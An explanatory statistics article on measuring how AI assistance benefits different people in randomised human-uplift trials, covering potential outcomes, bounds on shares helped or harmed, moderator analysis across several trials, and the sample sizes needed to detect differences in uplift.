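# Estimating Who Gains Most from AI Assistance in Small Randomised Trials

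## What is uplift, and can it be known for one person?

A human-uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers give participants a task and randomly choose who may use the AI. Those who may use it form the AI arm, and the rest form the control arm, which does the same task without the AI, often with ordinary tools such as a search engine. Random assignment gives the two arms roughly the same mix of ability, experience and enthusiasm, so if their results differ by more than luck would explain, the AI is the likely cause. Benchmarks, the fixed question sets developers use to score their models, can't measure this effect because no person takes part in them.

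Much of the interest in these trials comes from worry about misuse. Many leading AI companies have committed to regular tests for dangerous capabilities, including help with chemical and biological weapons, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting such tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). Other trials concern education, software development or political persuasion.

The headline result is usually an average, which can hide large differences between people. A mean gain of two points on a 100-point test could mean that everybody gained two points, or that 5% of people gained forty and the rest gained nothing. The difference is important for assessing misuse, since a handful of people who become able to do something dangerous may matter more than a slight improvement in everyone else. It also matters to an employer deciding whom to train on the tool, and to a school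 asking whether AI access widens the gaps between its pupils. The average can even be near zero while some groups gain a lot and others lose. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for the field, gives this as a reason to look beyond the average.

The same work describes how organisations use the word "uplift" differently. RAND, a US research institute, applies it to any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, uses it for studies of how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks in the real world. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses it mainly for weapons risks but does not define how to measure it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, rarely uses the word, and has applied it to changes in performance from one model version to the next, which involves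 no human comparison. Data scientists use "uplift modeling" to mean predicting which individuals will respond to a treatment of any kind.

Uplift is the change in a person's or group's performance caused by access to AI, and it can be negative. The comparison includes participants in the AI arm who hardly open the chatbot, so it measures the effect of offering AI.

### One person, two possible results

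Statisticians describe uplift with potential outcomes. Each participant has two of them: Y(1), the result that person would get with access to AI, and Y(0), the result the same person would get without it. The individual effect is the difference:

D = Y(1) − Y(0)

The average effect, or ATE (average treatment effect), is the mean of that difference over all participants, with E standing for the mean:

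ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

Between the two lies the conditional average effect, or CATE. This is the mean among people who share the same measured characteristics x, for instance the same age, years of experience and score on a test before the trial:

tau(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

*HTE I*, a tutorial chapter on effects that differ between people, describes tau(x) as a "localized" version of the average effect.

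Suppose a participant is assigned to the AI arm and scores 62, which is her Y(1). Her Y(0) is the score she would have had in the control arm, which nobody can observe. Testing her again without AI helps only if we assume that she learned nothing from the first attempt and that nothing else about her has changed.

A trial can estimate the average uplift even though it never observes D for any one person. The mean score in the AI arm estimates the mean of Y(1) for everyone in the trial, and the mean score in the control arm estimates the mean of Y(0). Because the mean of a difference equals the difference of the means, subtracting the control mean from the AI mean estimates the ATE. The same subtraction works within a group. For example, the mean score of novices in the AI arm minus the mean score of novices in the control arm estimates tau(x) for novices. Subtraction does not work for any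 quantity that depends on how the two results pair up within one person, such as the number of people who did worse with AI than they would have done without it.

It is also somewhat unclear what counts as one person's effect. In *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom*, Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026) point out that a person's effect can change from one run of a study to the next, that chance affects the outcome of each attempt, and that the measurement has errors. A novice whose cells die after one careless movement might have kept them alive on another day with the same help. The effect can be defined for that day or as an average over many such days, and Bynum and colleagues find that different definitions can give opposite answers about whether the same person gained or lost.

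### The best guess for a person is a group average

Since nobody can observe D, the practical question is how best to predict it. Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, show that the answer is tau(x), if "best" means the smallest average squared error. Take everybody with characteristics x and guess the same number g for each of them. The error then splits into two parts:

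E[(D − g)² | X = x] = E[(D − tau(x))² | X = x] + (tau(x) − g)²

The first part is the spread of individual effects around their group's mean, which does not depend on g. The second part is zero when g equals tau(x). (The cross term drops out because D − tau(x) averages zero within the group.) A method that estimates tau(x) well therefore predicts individual effects as well as the measured characteristics permit. Those predictions may still be poor, and we cannot tell from the trial how poor, because the first part depends on the unseen pairs.

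*On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" (CATE) and "Individual Treatment Effects" (ITE)* (Vegetabile, 2021) gives an example in which the CATE shows none of the variation in individual effects. Each person's effect is 1 + x + z, where the researchers measure x but not z, and z has three times the standard deviation of x. If x and z have a correlation of −1/3, people with a higher x have a z that is, on average, lower by the same amount, so tau(x) equals 1 at every value of x. An analyst would be correct to report that average uplift doesn't depend on x. Yet individual effects have a standard deviation of about 2.8 and, under the normal distributions that Vegetabile assumes, roughly 36% of people end up worse off. A larger sample would only confirm the constant average, and the researchers would have to measure z to see the differences between people.

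Even in a perfectly randomised trial, there is no single tau(x), because it depends on which characteristics the analyst records. In Vegetabile's second example, the effect is 1 + x₁² − x₂² + z², with all three characteristics independent and centred on zero. An analyst who records only x₁ correctly finds that people far from the middle of x₁ gain most on average, while one who records only x₂ correctly finds that people far from the middle of x₂ gain least on average.

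### How many people did the AI help?

The average effect of AI can differ widely from its effect on one person, as a 2025 trial shows. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet plus AI. One task was cell culture, which meant keeping human cells alive and multiplying through three transfers to fresh containers. 55.3% succeeded at this task without AI, and 68.8% succeeded with it.

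The 13.5 points are the share of participants AI helped minus the share it harmed, so AI may have helped more than 13.5% of them. With a yes/no result, there are four kinds of participant. Some fail either way and some succeed either way. Some fail without AI and succeed with it, so AI helps them. The rest succeed without AI and fail with it, perhaps because they followed bad advice, so AI harms them. Many combinations of these groups give the same 13.5-point difference. Three of them, worked out from the two success rates, are below.

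| | Fail either way | Helped by AI | Harmed by AI | Succeed either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI harms nobody | 31.2% | 13.5% | 0% | 55.3% |
| Success with AI is unrelated to success without it | 13.9% | 30.8% | 17.3% | 38.0% |
| AI harms as many as the data allow | 0% | 44.7% | 31.2% | 24.1% |

All three rows give 55.3% success without AI (the sum of the last two columns) and 68.8% with it (the sum of the second and fourth), so the trial's results fit them equally well.

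The limits follow from simple counting. Write p0 for the success rate without AI and p1 for the rate with it:

share helped: at least max(0, p1 − p0), at most min(p1, 1 − p0)

share harmed: at least max(0, p0 − p1), at most min(p0, 1 − p1)

Without AI, 44.7% of people would fail, and with it, 31.2% do. AI can help only people in the first group, by turning failure into success, and harm only people in the second, by turning success into failure. Since the failure rate falls by 13.5 percentage points, AI helps between 13.5% and 44.7% of people and harms between 0 and 31.2%. It therefore helps at least 30% of those who would fail without it, and possibly all of them.

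These ranges treat the two success rates as exact, but Hong and colleagues put the difference at 13.6 points before rounding, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.8 to 28.1. A bigger trial would reduce this uncertainty, but Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that even unlimited data cannot determine the share harmed unless the measured characteristics perfectly predict the result in at least one arm. In his simplest example, a treatment with an average effect of exactly zero harms a quarter of the population and helps another quarter.

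Knowing more about the participants narrows the range. Liang and Wu (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, credit the basic limits to Gadbury and colleagues in 2004 and show that one can compute them within groups and then average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test before the trial had split the novices into two equal halves. Success rises from 80% to 95% in the stronger half and from 30.6% to 42.6% in the weaker half, which reproduces the overall rates. Only 5% of the stronger half fail with AI, so it can have harmed at most 5% of them. It can have harmed at most 30.6% of the weaker half, because only that share succeed without it. The maximum share harmed overall drops from 31.2% to 17.8%, and the maximum share helped drops from 44.7% to 31.3%.

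*The Promises of Multiple Experiments* (2025) calls the two quantities the treatment benefit rate and the treatment harm rate. Analysts can narrow the range for either rate to a single number only by assuming something about how the two potential outcomes are related, as in the first two rows of the table. Liang and Wu object that no data from the trial can test such an assumption. That seems right, though the assumption that AI harms nobody may be easier to defend on some tasks than on others.

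*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues, after practice runs with volunteers, that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour instead of formally testing whether uplift occurred. A detailed record can show that a participant got stuck on a step, asked the chatbot and moved on, which makes it plausible that the chatbot helped. But the record contains only that participant's outcome with AI, not the outcome without it, and it gives no estimate of how much more one group gains than another.

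### Predicting success and predicting uplift

A prognostic characteristic predicts how well people perform, whether or not it predicts uplift. A moderator is a characteristic, measured before the trial, along which uplift differs. Consider an invented trial of AI help on a 100-point programming test:

| Group | Mean score without AI | Mean score with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced programmers | 70 | 80 | 10 |
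| Novices | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Native English speakers | 55 | 70 | 15 |
| Other participants | 55 | 60 | 5 |

Experience is strongly prognostic but does not moderate uplift, since experienced programmers and novices both gain ten points. Language does not predict scores without AI, yet native speakers gain three times as much as non-native speakers. Somebody who looked only at the AI arm would see experienced programmers scoring 80 and novices 50, and might wrongly conclude that experts gain more from the tool.

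A regression keeps the two apart. Let W be 1 in the AI arm and 0 in the control arm, and let G be 1 for members of the group in question:

Y = b0 + b1 × W + b2 × G + b3 × W × G

Here b2 is the gap between the two groups when neither uses AI, and b3 is the interaction, which is the difference in uplift between the groups. For experience, b2 is 30 and b3 is 0. For language, b2 is 0 and b3 is 10.

Many characteristics predict both the outcome and the size of the treatment effect. *HTE I* fits a regression with an interaction term to a US survey that asked whether the government spends too much on either "welfare" or "assistance to the poor". Under one wording, the share answering yes differed by 15.5 points between two political groups. Switching to the other wording cut that share by 37.6 points in one group and 26.3 in the other, an interaction of 11.3 points.

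### Gains on which scale?

Which group gains most from AI assistance can depend on how gain is measured, even when every group's success rates are known exactly. Suppose AI raises success from 5% to 10% among novices and from 50% to 60% among experts. Novices gain more by ratio, since their success rate doubles while the experts' rises by a fifth, but experts gain more in percentage points, ten against five. In this example, novices also gain more in odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), which multiply by about 2.1 for novices and 1.5 for experts.

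The conflict is hard to avoid. If two groups start from different success rates and AI changes those rates at all, their uplift cannot be equal both as a difference and as a ratio, so a characteristic that is no moderator on one scale will be one on the other. The tasks in the biology trial rank differently in the same way. Cell culture shows the largest difference, 13.6 points, with a ratio of 1.25. RNA quantification, which means measuring how much of a genetic molecule a sample contains, shows only 3.8 points but the highest ratio, 1.58, because so few people managed it in either arm. (Neither difference was statistically significant.)

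tau(x) is defined as a difference, which suits questions about numbers of people. If a thousand novices and a thousand experts attempt the task, AI adds 50 successes among the novices and 100 among the experts. A ratio measures change relative to where a group started, which may matter more to someone worried about people who could previously do almost nothing. In the survey on government spending, the choice of scale reverses the order of the groups. The share of yes answers fell from 47.9% to 10.3% in one group, a drop of 37.6 points or 78%, and from 32.5% to 6.2% in the other, a drop of 26.3 points or 81%.

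## What have trials of AI assistance found about who gains most?

Hong and colleagues describe their biology trial, the source of the cell culture figures above, as the largest public trial of how AI affects novices' laboratory work. They looked for moderators and found none.

The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The 76 people in the control arm could use the internet but not AI tools. The 77 in the AI arm could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before random assignment, and nobody received training in the laboratory work.

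The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five in the control arm (6.6%) succeeded. The P-value, which is the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference, was 0.76. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without, and a co-author of the trial, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, says the result surprised most of them. AI may still have helped somewhat. Success rates were higher with AI on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues later fitted a model to all five tasks and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with AI, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

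Nine successes are far too few to divide by age, experience or any other characteristic, so Hong and colleagues tested for moderators only on cell culture, where 95 people succeeded. They planned the three tests below before learning who was in which arm. For each characteristic, they fitted one regression with an interaction term and one without, then checked whether the term improved the fit by more than chance would.

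| Characteristic | Odds ratio in control arm | Odds ratio in AI arm | AI arm divided by control arm (95% interval) | P for the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonverbal reasoning | 1.95 | 1.84 | 0.94 (0.39 to 2.27) | 0.90 |
| Biology experience | 1.21 | 0.82 | 0.68 (0.34 to 1.36) | 0.27 |
| Experience with AI models | 1.35 | 0.78 | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.16) | 0.12 |

An odds ratio of 1.95 means that a person one standard deviation higher on the reasoning test had 1.95 times the odds of success. The fourth column shows the interaction, where a value below 1 means that AI raised the odds less for people who had more of the characteristic.

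None of the interactions is significant, but the intervals are wide enough to include large differences. Judging by the overall success rates, AI multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. With an interaction of 0.57 for experience with AI models, that becomes about 3.1 for people one standard deviation below the average in experience and 1.0 for people one standard deviation above it. The best single estimate is therefore that people new to AI gained a lot and experienced users gained nothing, but the interval also allows for no difference. I would not read much into this estimate, because people with more AI experience also had better odds of success in the control arm, where nobody could use AI.

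 The sample also says little about expertise, because nobody with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience could take part.

### Significant in one arm and not in the other

Reasoning scores had almost the same association with success in both arms, with odds ratios of 1.95 in the control arm and 1.84 in the AI arm. The association was significant at the 0.05 level in the control arm (P = 0.020) but not in the AI arm (P = 0.075), where the estimate was slightly smaller and slightly less precise. An analyst who compared only the P values could easily make the mistake of concluding that reasoning matters only for people without AI, and that AI therefore helps weak reasoners most.

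The right test is of the difference itself. It is easiest in logarithms, which turn a ratio into a subtraction. The standard errors here come from the published intervals:

control arm: ln 1.95 = 0.668, standard error 0.289

AI arm: ln 1.84 = 0.610, standard error 0.344

difference: 0.610 − 0.668 = −0.058

standard error of the difference: √(0.289² + 0.344²) = 0.449

The difference is about an eighth of its standard error. Converted back from logarithms, it gives a ratio of 0.94 with an interval from 0.39 to about 2.27, as in the table. The mistake of comparing whether each group's effect is significant can also hide a real moderator. If AI helps one group and harms another, the two effects may differ significantly even though neither is significant on its own.

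(There is a separate problem with the reasoning result. Participants took the test at the end of the trial, and only 127 of them took it, so it isn't strictly a moderator as defined above.)

*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) appears to make the same mistake in a much larger trial. The researchers took 31,020 preprints (papers posted online before journal publication), emailed AI-written comments on a random half to their authors, and counted the new versions posted within a month. The comments added 0.005 revisions per paper, an increase of 12.55% over the control arm. When the researchers split the papers in four ways, the effect was significant for authors outside English-speaking countries, for papers with fewer references, for authors with shorter careers, and for authors with a lower h-index (a measure of how much other scientists cite someone).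 It was not significant in the four opposite groups (P = 0.98, 0.63, 0.31 and 0.28). The researchers conclude that AI feedback may help most where scientists have least access to criticism, but their results include no test of the difference between any two groups.

We can do a rough version of that test for the h-index. A P-value of 0.31 corresponds to an effect about 1.0 standard errors from zero, and one between 0.01 and 0.05 to an effect 2.0 to 2.6 standard errors from zero. If both effects are positive and equally precise, the difference between them has a P-value between 0.27 and 0.5. The split by language looks stronger, but it needs a direct test too. All four splits point the same way, but this is only modest support because they overlap, since scientists early in their careers usually have a low h-index. A new version also shows only that the authors revised their paper after receiving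 the comments, and the revision may not have improved it.

### Evidence that weaker performers gain more

The best evidence comes from Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* They designed their trial to compare the gains of two education groups and registered that comparison in advance. They recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45, of whom 520 had completed less than half of a post-secondary course, if any, and 654 had gone further. Each participant read an email from a fictional boss about a business in trouble, studied a short report, and wrote a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. About half had an assistant running OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with the report already loaded. A different AI model graded the replies from 0 to 10 against a fixed rubric, and two students who graded a tenth of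 them by hand gave similar marks.

AI access raised scores by 1.242 standard deviations among the less educated and by 0.834 among the more educated. In the regression from the previous section, with G equal to 1 for the more educated group, b1 is 1.242, b2 is 0.548 and the interaction, b3, is −0.408, which is significant at the 1% level. AI access cut the more educated group's lead from 0.548 standard deviations to 0.139, a reduction of about three quarters.

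Everyone then answered questions about the same business problem without AI. The less educated kept a significant gain of 0.171 standard deviations, while the more educated had a non-significant gain of 0.071. Cruces and colleagues report a difference of 0.100 between the two gains (P = 0.40), so the trial doesn't show that the less educated retained more.

About a third of the people assigned to an arm never finished the trial, although the share was similar in both arms. Cruces and colleagues suspect that 13% of the control arm used AI against the rules, which would make the measured uplift too small.

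Their finding fits earlier work. In 2023, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond reported that after customer support staff received an AI assistant, novices and less skilled workers resolved roughly 30 to 34% more issues per hour, while the most experienced gained little. Cruces and colleagues also cite an experiment with 758 management consultants, in which weaker performers improved by about 43% and those in the top half by 17%.

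A large experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, goes further and suggests that AI can harm the best workers. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,940 customer service agents, all with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, 2,895 of them, chosen at random, had an assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Agents could send the suggestion, edit it or ignore it. On average, access raised customer ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale and cut the time needed to identify the customer's issue by 8.2%. It did not change how often customers came back with the same problem.

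Ni and colleagues then sorted the agents into fifths by their average customer rating in the four weeks before the experiment.

| Fifth, by earlier rating | Earlier rating, AI arm | Raw change in rating, AI arm | Estimated effect on rating | Estimated effect on time to identify the issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2.184 | +0.797 | +0.812 | −6.6% |
| Second | 2.881 | +0.264 | +0.185 | −11.0% |
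| Middle | 3.271 | +0.135 | +0.076 | −11.5% |
| Fourth | 3.637 | +0.029 | −0.024 | −7.4% |
| Highest | 4.008 | −0.162 | −0.283 | −4.0% |

The estimated effect on ratings falls steadily from the lowest-performing fifth of agents to the highest, whose ratings dropped significantly. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted the routines of the best agents, who handle several chats at once. When these agents used it, they spent more time away from each chat and replied more slowly in the chat's later stages.

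Part of this pattern may be regression to the mean. Ni and colleagues sorted agents by their average rating in a single month, when each agent received roughly 40 ratings. Individual ratings vary so much that luck alone would typically move an agent's average by about 0.3 points. The lowest fifth therefore includes many agents who had just had a bad month and would have recovered without any help, and the highest fifth includes many who had just had a good one.

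Comparing the lowest fifth of the AI arm with the lowest fifth of the control arm over the same weeks would remove this problem, since both would recover equally. But the regression that Ni and colleagues report lists no term for each fifth's own change over time, so it seems to compare each fifth of the AI arm with the trend among all agents. The estimated effect in the lowest fifth (0.812) is almost identical to the raw change (0.797), which supports this reading, because subtracting any recovery among similar agents without AI would have made the effect smaller than the raw change. It is also hard to believe their estimate that using the assistant in every chat would raise the lowest fifth's ratings by 2.144 points, since that would take them to about 4.3, above the best agents' earlier average.

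Some of the harm to top agents may be real. Their customers came back with the same problem slightly more often, by 0.9 percentage points. Regression to the mean should affect this measure less, because Ni and colleagues did not use it to sort the agents. Still, the experiment's estimate of how much more the weaker agents gained is probably too high.

### Evidence that skilled AI users gain more

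Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, found a different moderator. Their 179 participants, mostly engineering undergraduates at Texas A&M University, spent at least three hours a day for three days teaching themselves how large language models work. The AI arm could use only the free version of ChatGPT. The control arm could use textbooks, videos, other students and anything else except AI models. In an exam afterwards, the AI arm averaged 56% and the control arm 48%.

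Skill in using AI significantly moderated the uplift (P < 0.05), but grades (P = 0.59) and prior knowledge of the subject (P = 0.2) did not. Anand and Idan define this skill as the ability to write good prompts, check the answers and refine them. They tested the interaction between AI access and skill by comparing the arms, so the result concerns uplift and not merely how well skilled users score. In a further test, students who knew little about the subject gained more than others, but only if they were good at using AI.

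The evidence is weaker than the paper's conclusions suggest. Anand and Idan give no size or interval for the interaction, so readers cannot tell how much difference skill makes. They also give no number for their claim that unskilled users gained little or even lost. Their account of how they measured skill is inconsistent. They say in one passage that students rated their own skill before the trial, and in another that the researchers inferred it from behaviour instead. If the behaviour came after random assignment, AI access could have affected the measure.

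Dropout is another problem. Twenty people left the control arm before the exam and only nine left the AI arm, and the analysis covers only those who stayed. Anand and Idan take the imbalance as a sign that students valued the AI. If so, students skilled with AI may have been especially likely to leave when they couldn't use it, and the skilled students who remained in the control arm may not be comparable with those in the AI arm.

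Cruces and colleagues found that more educated participants gave the AI assistant more detailed instructions and were less likely to paste its text unchanged. Such measures of how people used the assistant accounted for almost half of the variation in scores among those who used it. But these comparisons are within the AI arm, so they show who did well with AI, not who gained from it. In the biology trial, heavier use of AI did not predict success.

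Two other studies that Cruces and colleagues cite found larger gains among people who were already better at the task. In a field experiment with entrepreneurs in Kenya, an AI business assistant had no significant average effect on revenue and profit, but it helped businesses that had been doing well and hurt those that had been doing badly. In a university debating competition, stronger debaters gained more.

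### Why do the results conflict?

Separating skill at the task from skill with AI resolves some of the conflict. Anand and Idan found the largest gains among people who were bad at the task but good with AI, which is compatible with the Argentine result. The biology trial does not support either pattern, although its uncertain estimates lean towards larger gains for people with less experience of both biology and AI.

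The Kenyan experiment is harder to reconcile with the Argentine one, since both concern people's performance before they had AI. The most plausible explanation is that the tasks differed. If AI can do nearly all of a task, everyone who uses it ends up at about the same level, so those who started lowest gain most. This was roughly true of the reply to the boss, where 64% of the people who used the assistant pasted its text in full. An entrepreneur has to decide which advice suits the business and then carry it out, so existing ability may determine how much the advice helps.

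Cruces and colleagues also tested the same people without AI, and the results give some support to this explanation. The less educated gained 0.408 standard deviations more than the more educated while AI was available, and 0.100 more after it was removed. The reported P-value implies an interval of about −0.13 to 0.33 for the second figure, which excludes 0.408, though the two tests use different scales. Anand and Idan's exam also measured what people had learned from AI, and prior knowledge did not significantly moderate the results there either.

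Even within one trial, who gains most can depend on the measure. At Alibaba, the lowest-rated agents had the largest estimated gains in customer ratings, but agents in the middle had the largest gains in how quickly they identified issues. In Argentina, less educated participants gained more in scores, but AI saved them 1.0 minutes compared with 1.5 for the more educated, although the difference in time saved was not significant.

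Ceiling effects are a less convincing explanation. A test with a maximum score can hide gains among people who already do well, and in the Argentine trial 21% of the more educated people with AI access scored at or near the maximum, against 13% of the less educated. But to cancel the difference of 0.408, the true performance of that 21% would have to average about 1.9 standard deviations above the maximum (0.408 divided by 0.21), even if the ceiling hid nothing among the less educated. This is more than the entire uplift in either group. At Alibaba, the top agents averaged 4.0 out of 5, so a ceiling could have limited their gains but not caused a loss.

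If the task explanation is right, who gains most will change as models improve. AI will be able to do more tasks almost alone, which should favour weaker performers on those tasks, while people's own skill will still matter on the rest. Cruces and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Benzell and Myers (2026) in which better AI can first narrow the gaps between workers and then widen them, or the reverse. Alibaba developed its assistant in 2023, and the biology and Argentine trials ran in 2025, so what these three trials found about who gains most may not hold for newer models.

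## How many participants does it take to compare uplift between groups?

The biology trial found no moderators among 153 people, while the Argentine trial found a clear one among 1,174. The difference in size alone could explain this. If the biology trial had contained a gap in uplift as large as the Argentine one, relative to the spread of results, it would have missed the gap about three times in four. That figure assumes the easiest case, in which researchers name two groups in advance and compare them. A method that also has to search for the groups would need at least as many participants to detect the same gap.

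### Why a difference in uplift is harder to estimate

Suppose that N participants are split evenly between the arms and that results have a standard deviation of s among similar people in the same arm. The mean of n results then has a variance of s²/n. When we subtract one independent mean from another, their variances add. The average effect is the difference between two means, each from N/2 people:

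variance of the average effect = s²/(N/2) + s²/(N/2) = 4s²/N

standard error = 2s/√N

Now divide the participants into two equal groups, such as novices and experts, with half of each group in each arm. The difference in uplift involves four means, each from only N/4 people:

variance of the difference in uplift = 4 × s²/(N/4) = 16s²/N

standard error = 4s/√N

The standard error doubles for two reasons. Each group's uplift estimate uses half as many participants, which multiplies the standard error by √2, and subtracting one uncertain estimate from another multiplies it by √2 again. If s is 20 points on a test, a trial with 100 participants has a standard error of 4 points for the average uplift and 8 points for the difference between the groups.

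Unequal groups make the comparison harder still. If one group's share of the participants is p, the variances of the two groups' uplifts add up as follows:

variance = 4s²/(Np) + 4s²/(N(1 − p)) = 4s²/(N p(1 − p))

standard error = 2s/√(N p(1 − p))

For a given precision, the trial needs the fewest participants when half of them are experts (p = 1/2). It needs 56% more if only 20% are experts, and 2.8 times as many if only 10% are.

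In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), the statistician Andrew Gelman used a simulation to check the formulas for equal groups. With 1,000 random results and a standard deviation of 10, the standard errors were 0.63 for the average effect and 1.26 for the interaction, as the formulas predicted.

His simulation also shows how the regression from the first section can be misread. Because that regression codes both the arm (W) and the group (G) as 0 or 1, b1 is the uplift in the group coded 0, not the average uplift. Its standard error in the simulation was 0.89. Anyone who mistakes b1 for the average uplift will underestimate how much harder the interaction is to estimate.

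### The smallest difference a trial can detect

Researchers usually call an estimate significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the estimate will be significant only half the time, because chance is as likely to push it below that threshold as above it. For the estimate to be significant 80% of the time, the usual target for power, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Multiplying each standard error by 2.8 gives the smallest effect that a trial can reliably detect. The table shows our calculations for several trial sizes.

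| Participants | Average uplift | Difference between equal halves | Difference between groups of 20% and 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.79s | 1.58s | 1.98s |
| 153 (biology trial) | 0.45s | 0.91s | 1.13s |
| 179 (Anand and Idan) | 0.42s | 0.84s | 1.05s |
| 1,174 (Argentine trial) | 0.16s | 0.33s | 0.41s |
| 5,000 | 0.08s | 0.16s | 0.20s |

In the Argentine trial, Cruces and colleagues found that uplift differed between the education groups by 0.408 standard deviations, above the 0.33 that a trial of that size can detect. The very large average uplift, about one standard deviation, helped them. About 30 people would have been enough to detect that average, but detecting the difference between the groups takes about 750. Detecting the difference of 0.100 measured after the AI was removed would take about 12,500.

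Other well-known studies were smaller. Cruces and colleagues cite an experiment by Noy and Zhang in which access to ChatGPT improved the writing of 444 professionals by 0.45 standard deviations. With that sample, the smallest detectable difference in uplift between two equal halves is 0.53 standard deviations, which is larger than the average effect. Adjusting for earlier performance can lower this figure by reducing s. Cruces and colleagues also cite three field experiments with a combined 4,867 software developers, in which less experienced developers gained more from an AI coding assistant. That combined sample is close to the size in the last row of the table.

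### Four times the sample, or sixteen?

Since the standard error of the difference is twice as large, a trial needs four times as many people to detect a difference in uplift that is as large as the average uplift. If the difference is half as large as the average, it needs sixteen times as many. In general, the multiple is (2 × average uplift / difference in uplift)². Gelman's 2023 follow-up, which explains the rule in more detail, gives three examples with an average effect of 20:

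| Uplift in the two halves | Difference | Sample needed, relative to the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 15 and 25 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 and 30 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 and 40 | 40 | The same |

Gelman treats the first row, where a treatment works for everybody but somewhat better for some, as the typical case. He acknowledges that this is a judgment, and several readers objected that interactions need not be half the size of average effects.

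The size of the difference relative to the average effect varies widely across AI trials. In the Argentine trial the difference was about 40% of the average, which implies a multiple of 25. The gains of 43% and 17% among the management consultants imply a multiple of about 5. These differences are probably larger, relative to the average, than is typical, because researchers are more likely to notice and report large differences. The rule also fails when AI helps one group and harms another, as it did with the Kenyan entrepreneurs, because the average can then be harder to detect than the difference. One reader of the 2023 post suggested a version that needs no assumption about effect sizes, in which the confidence interval for the interaction is at least twice as wide as the one for the average effect.

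*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* tells researchers to expect interactions to need about four times the sample required for an average effect, which is right only if the difference in uplift between groups is as large as the average uplift. It also recommends a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 and, where nothing better is known, planning for an average effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. We calculate that, with 80% power, such a trial needs about 330 to 590 people to detect the average effect, 1,330 to 2,370 to detect an equally large difference between groups, and 5,300 to 9,500 to detect a difference half as large. Even the Argentine trial would have fewer people than required for a difference as large as the average effect.

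Researchers who have already run a trial on one group and want to add another need a different multiple of their original sample. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, shows that if the first study had 100 people and the effect is 70% smaller in the added group, the second study needs 800 people to detect the difference with the same power. A laboratory that had measured uplift in 100 novices, and suspected that experts gain 70% less, would need 400 novices and 400 experts to confirm it.

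All these figures assume that researchers know who belongs to which group. If a short questionnaire puts one in ten people in the wrong half, the measured difference in uplift shrinks by a fifth, because each half contains some members of the other. The trial then needs 56% more people to detect the difference.

Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. A trial with 80% power to detect the average effect has only 10% power to detect an interaction half that size. Gelman simulated a million such estimates and found that the significant ones overstated the true interaction more than threefold on average. At such low power, an estimate usually reaches significance only when chance has inflated it, so a large moderator effect in a small trial is likely to be much weaker than it looks, if it exists at all.

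### The cell culture task

For a result that is either success or failure, s is √(q(1 − q)), where q is the success rate. In the biology trial, 62% of participants succeeded at cell culture, so s is about 0.485, or 48.5 percentage points. Our calculations for equal halves are:

standard error of the difference in uplift = 4 × 48.5/√153 = 15.7 points

smallest difference detectable with 80% power = 2.8 × 15.7 = 44 points

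Few plausible moderators are strong enough to make uplift differ by 44 points between the two halves. With an average uplift of 13.5 points, AI would have to raise success by 35.5 points in one half and lower it by 8.5 points in the other.

If the difference in uplift between groups were 13.5 points, as large as the average uplift, the trial would have about a 14% chance of detecting it. An estimate would have to be at least 31 points to be statistically significant, which is more than twice the true difference. Reliably detecting a difference of 13.5 points would take about 1,600 participants, and detecting a difference half that size would take about 6,400.

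Hong and colleagues could detect somewhat smaller differences in their moderator tests because they kept each characteristic on its full scale instead of dividing people into halves. If a characteristic follows a bell curve, splitting it at the median loses so much information that the trial needs 57% more people to compensate. Using the full scale lowers the smallest detectable difference between the halves from 44 points to about 35, which is still very large.

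### When few people succeed

Hong and colleagues chose their sample size to detect the average effect on the three core tasks together. From pilot simulations, they expected 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete all three. They planned a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI, with a significance threshold of 0.05. They needed about 75 people per arm for 90% power, so they aimed to recruit 160 in total in case some dropped out.

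Even if these forecasts had been right, we calculate that the trial could have detected a difference in uplift between two equal halves of the participants only if the difference was at least about 42 points. That is almost twice the expected average uplift of 21.6 points, so nearly all the benefit would have had to go to one half.

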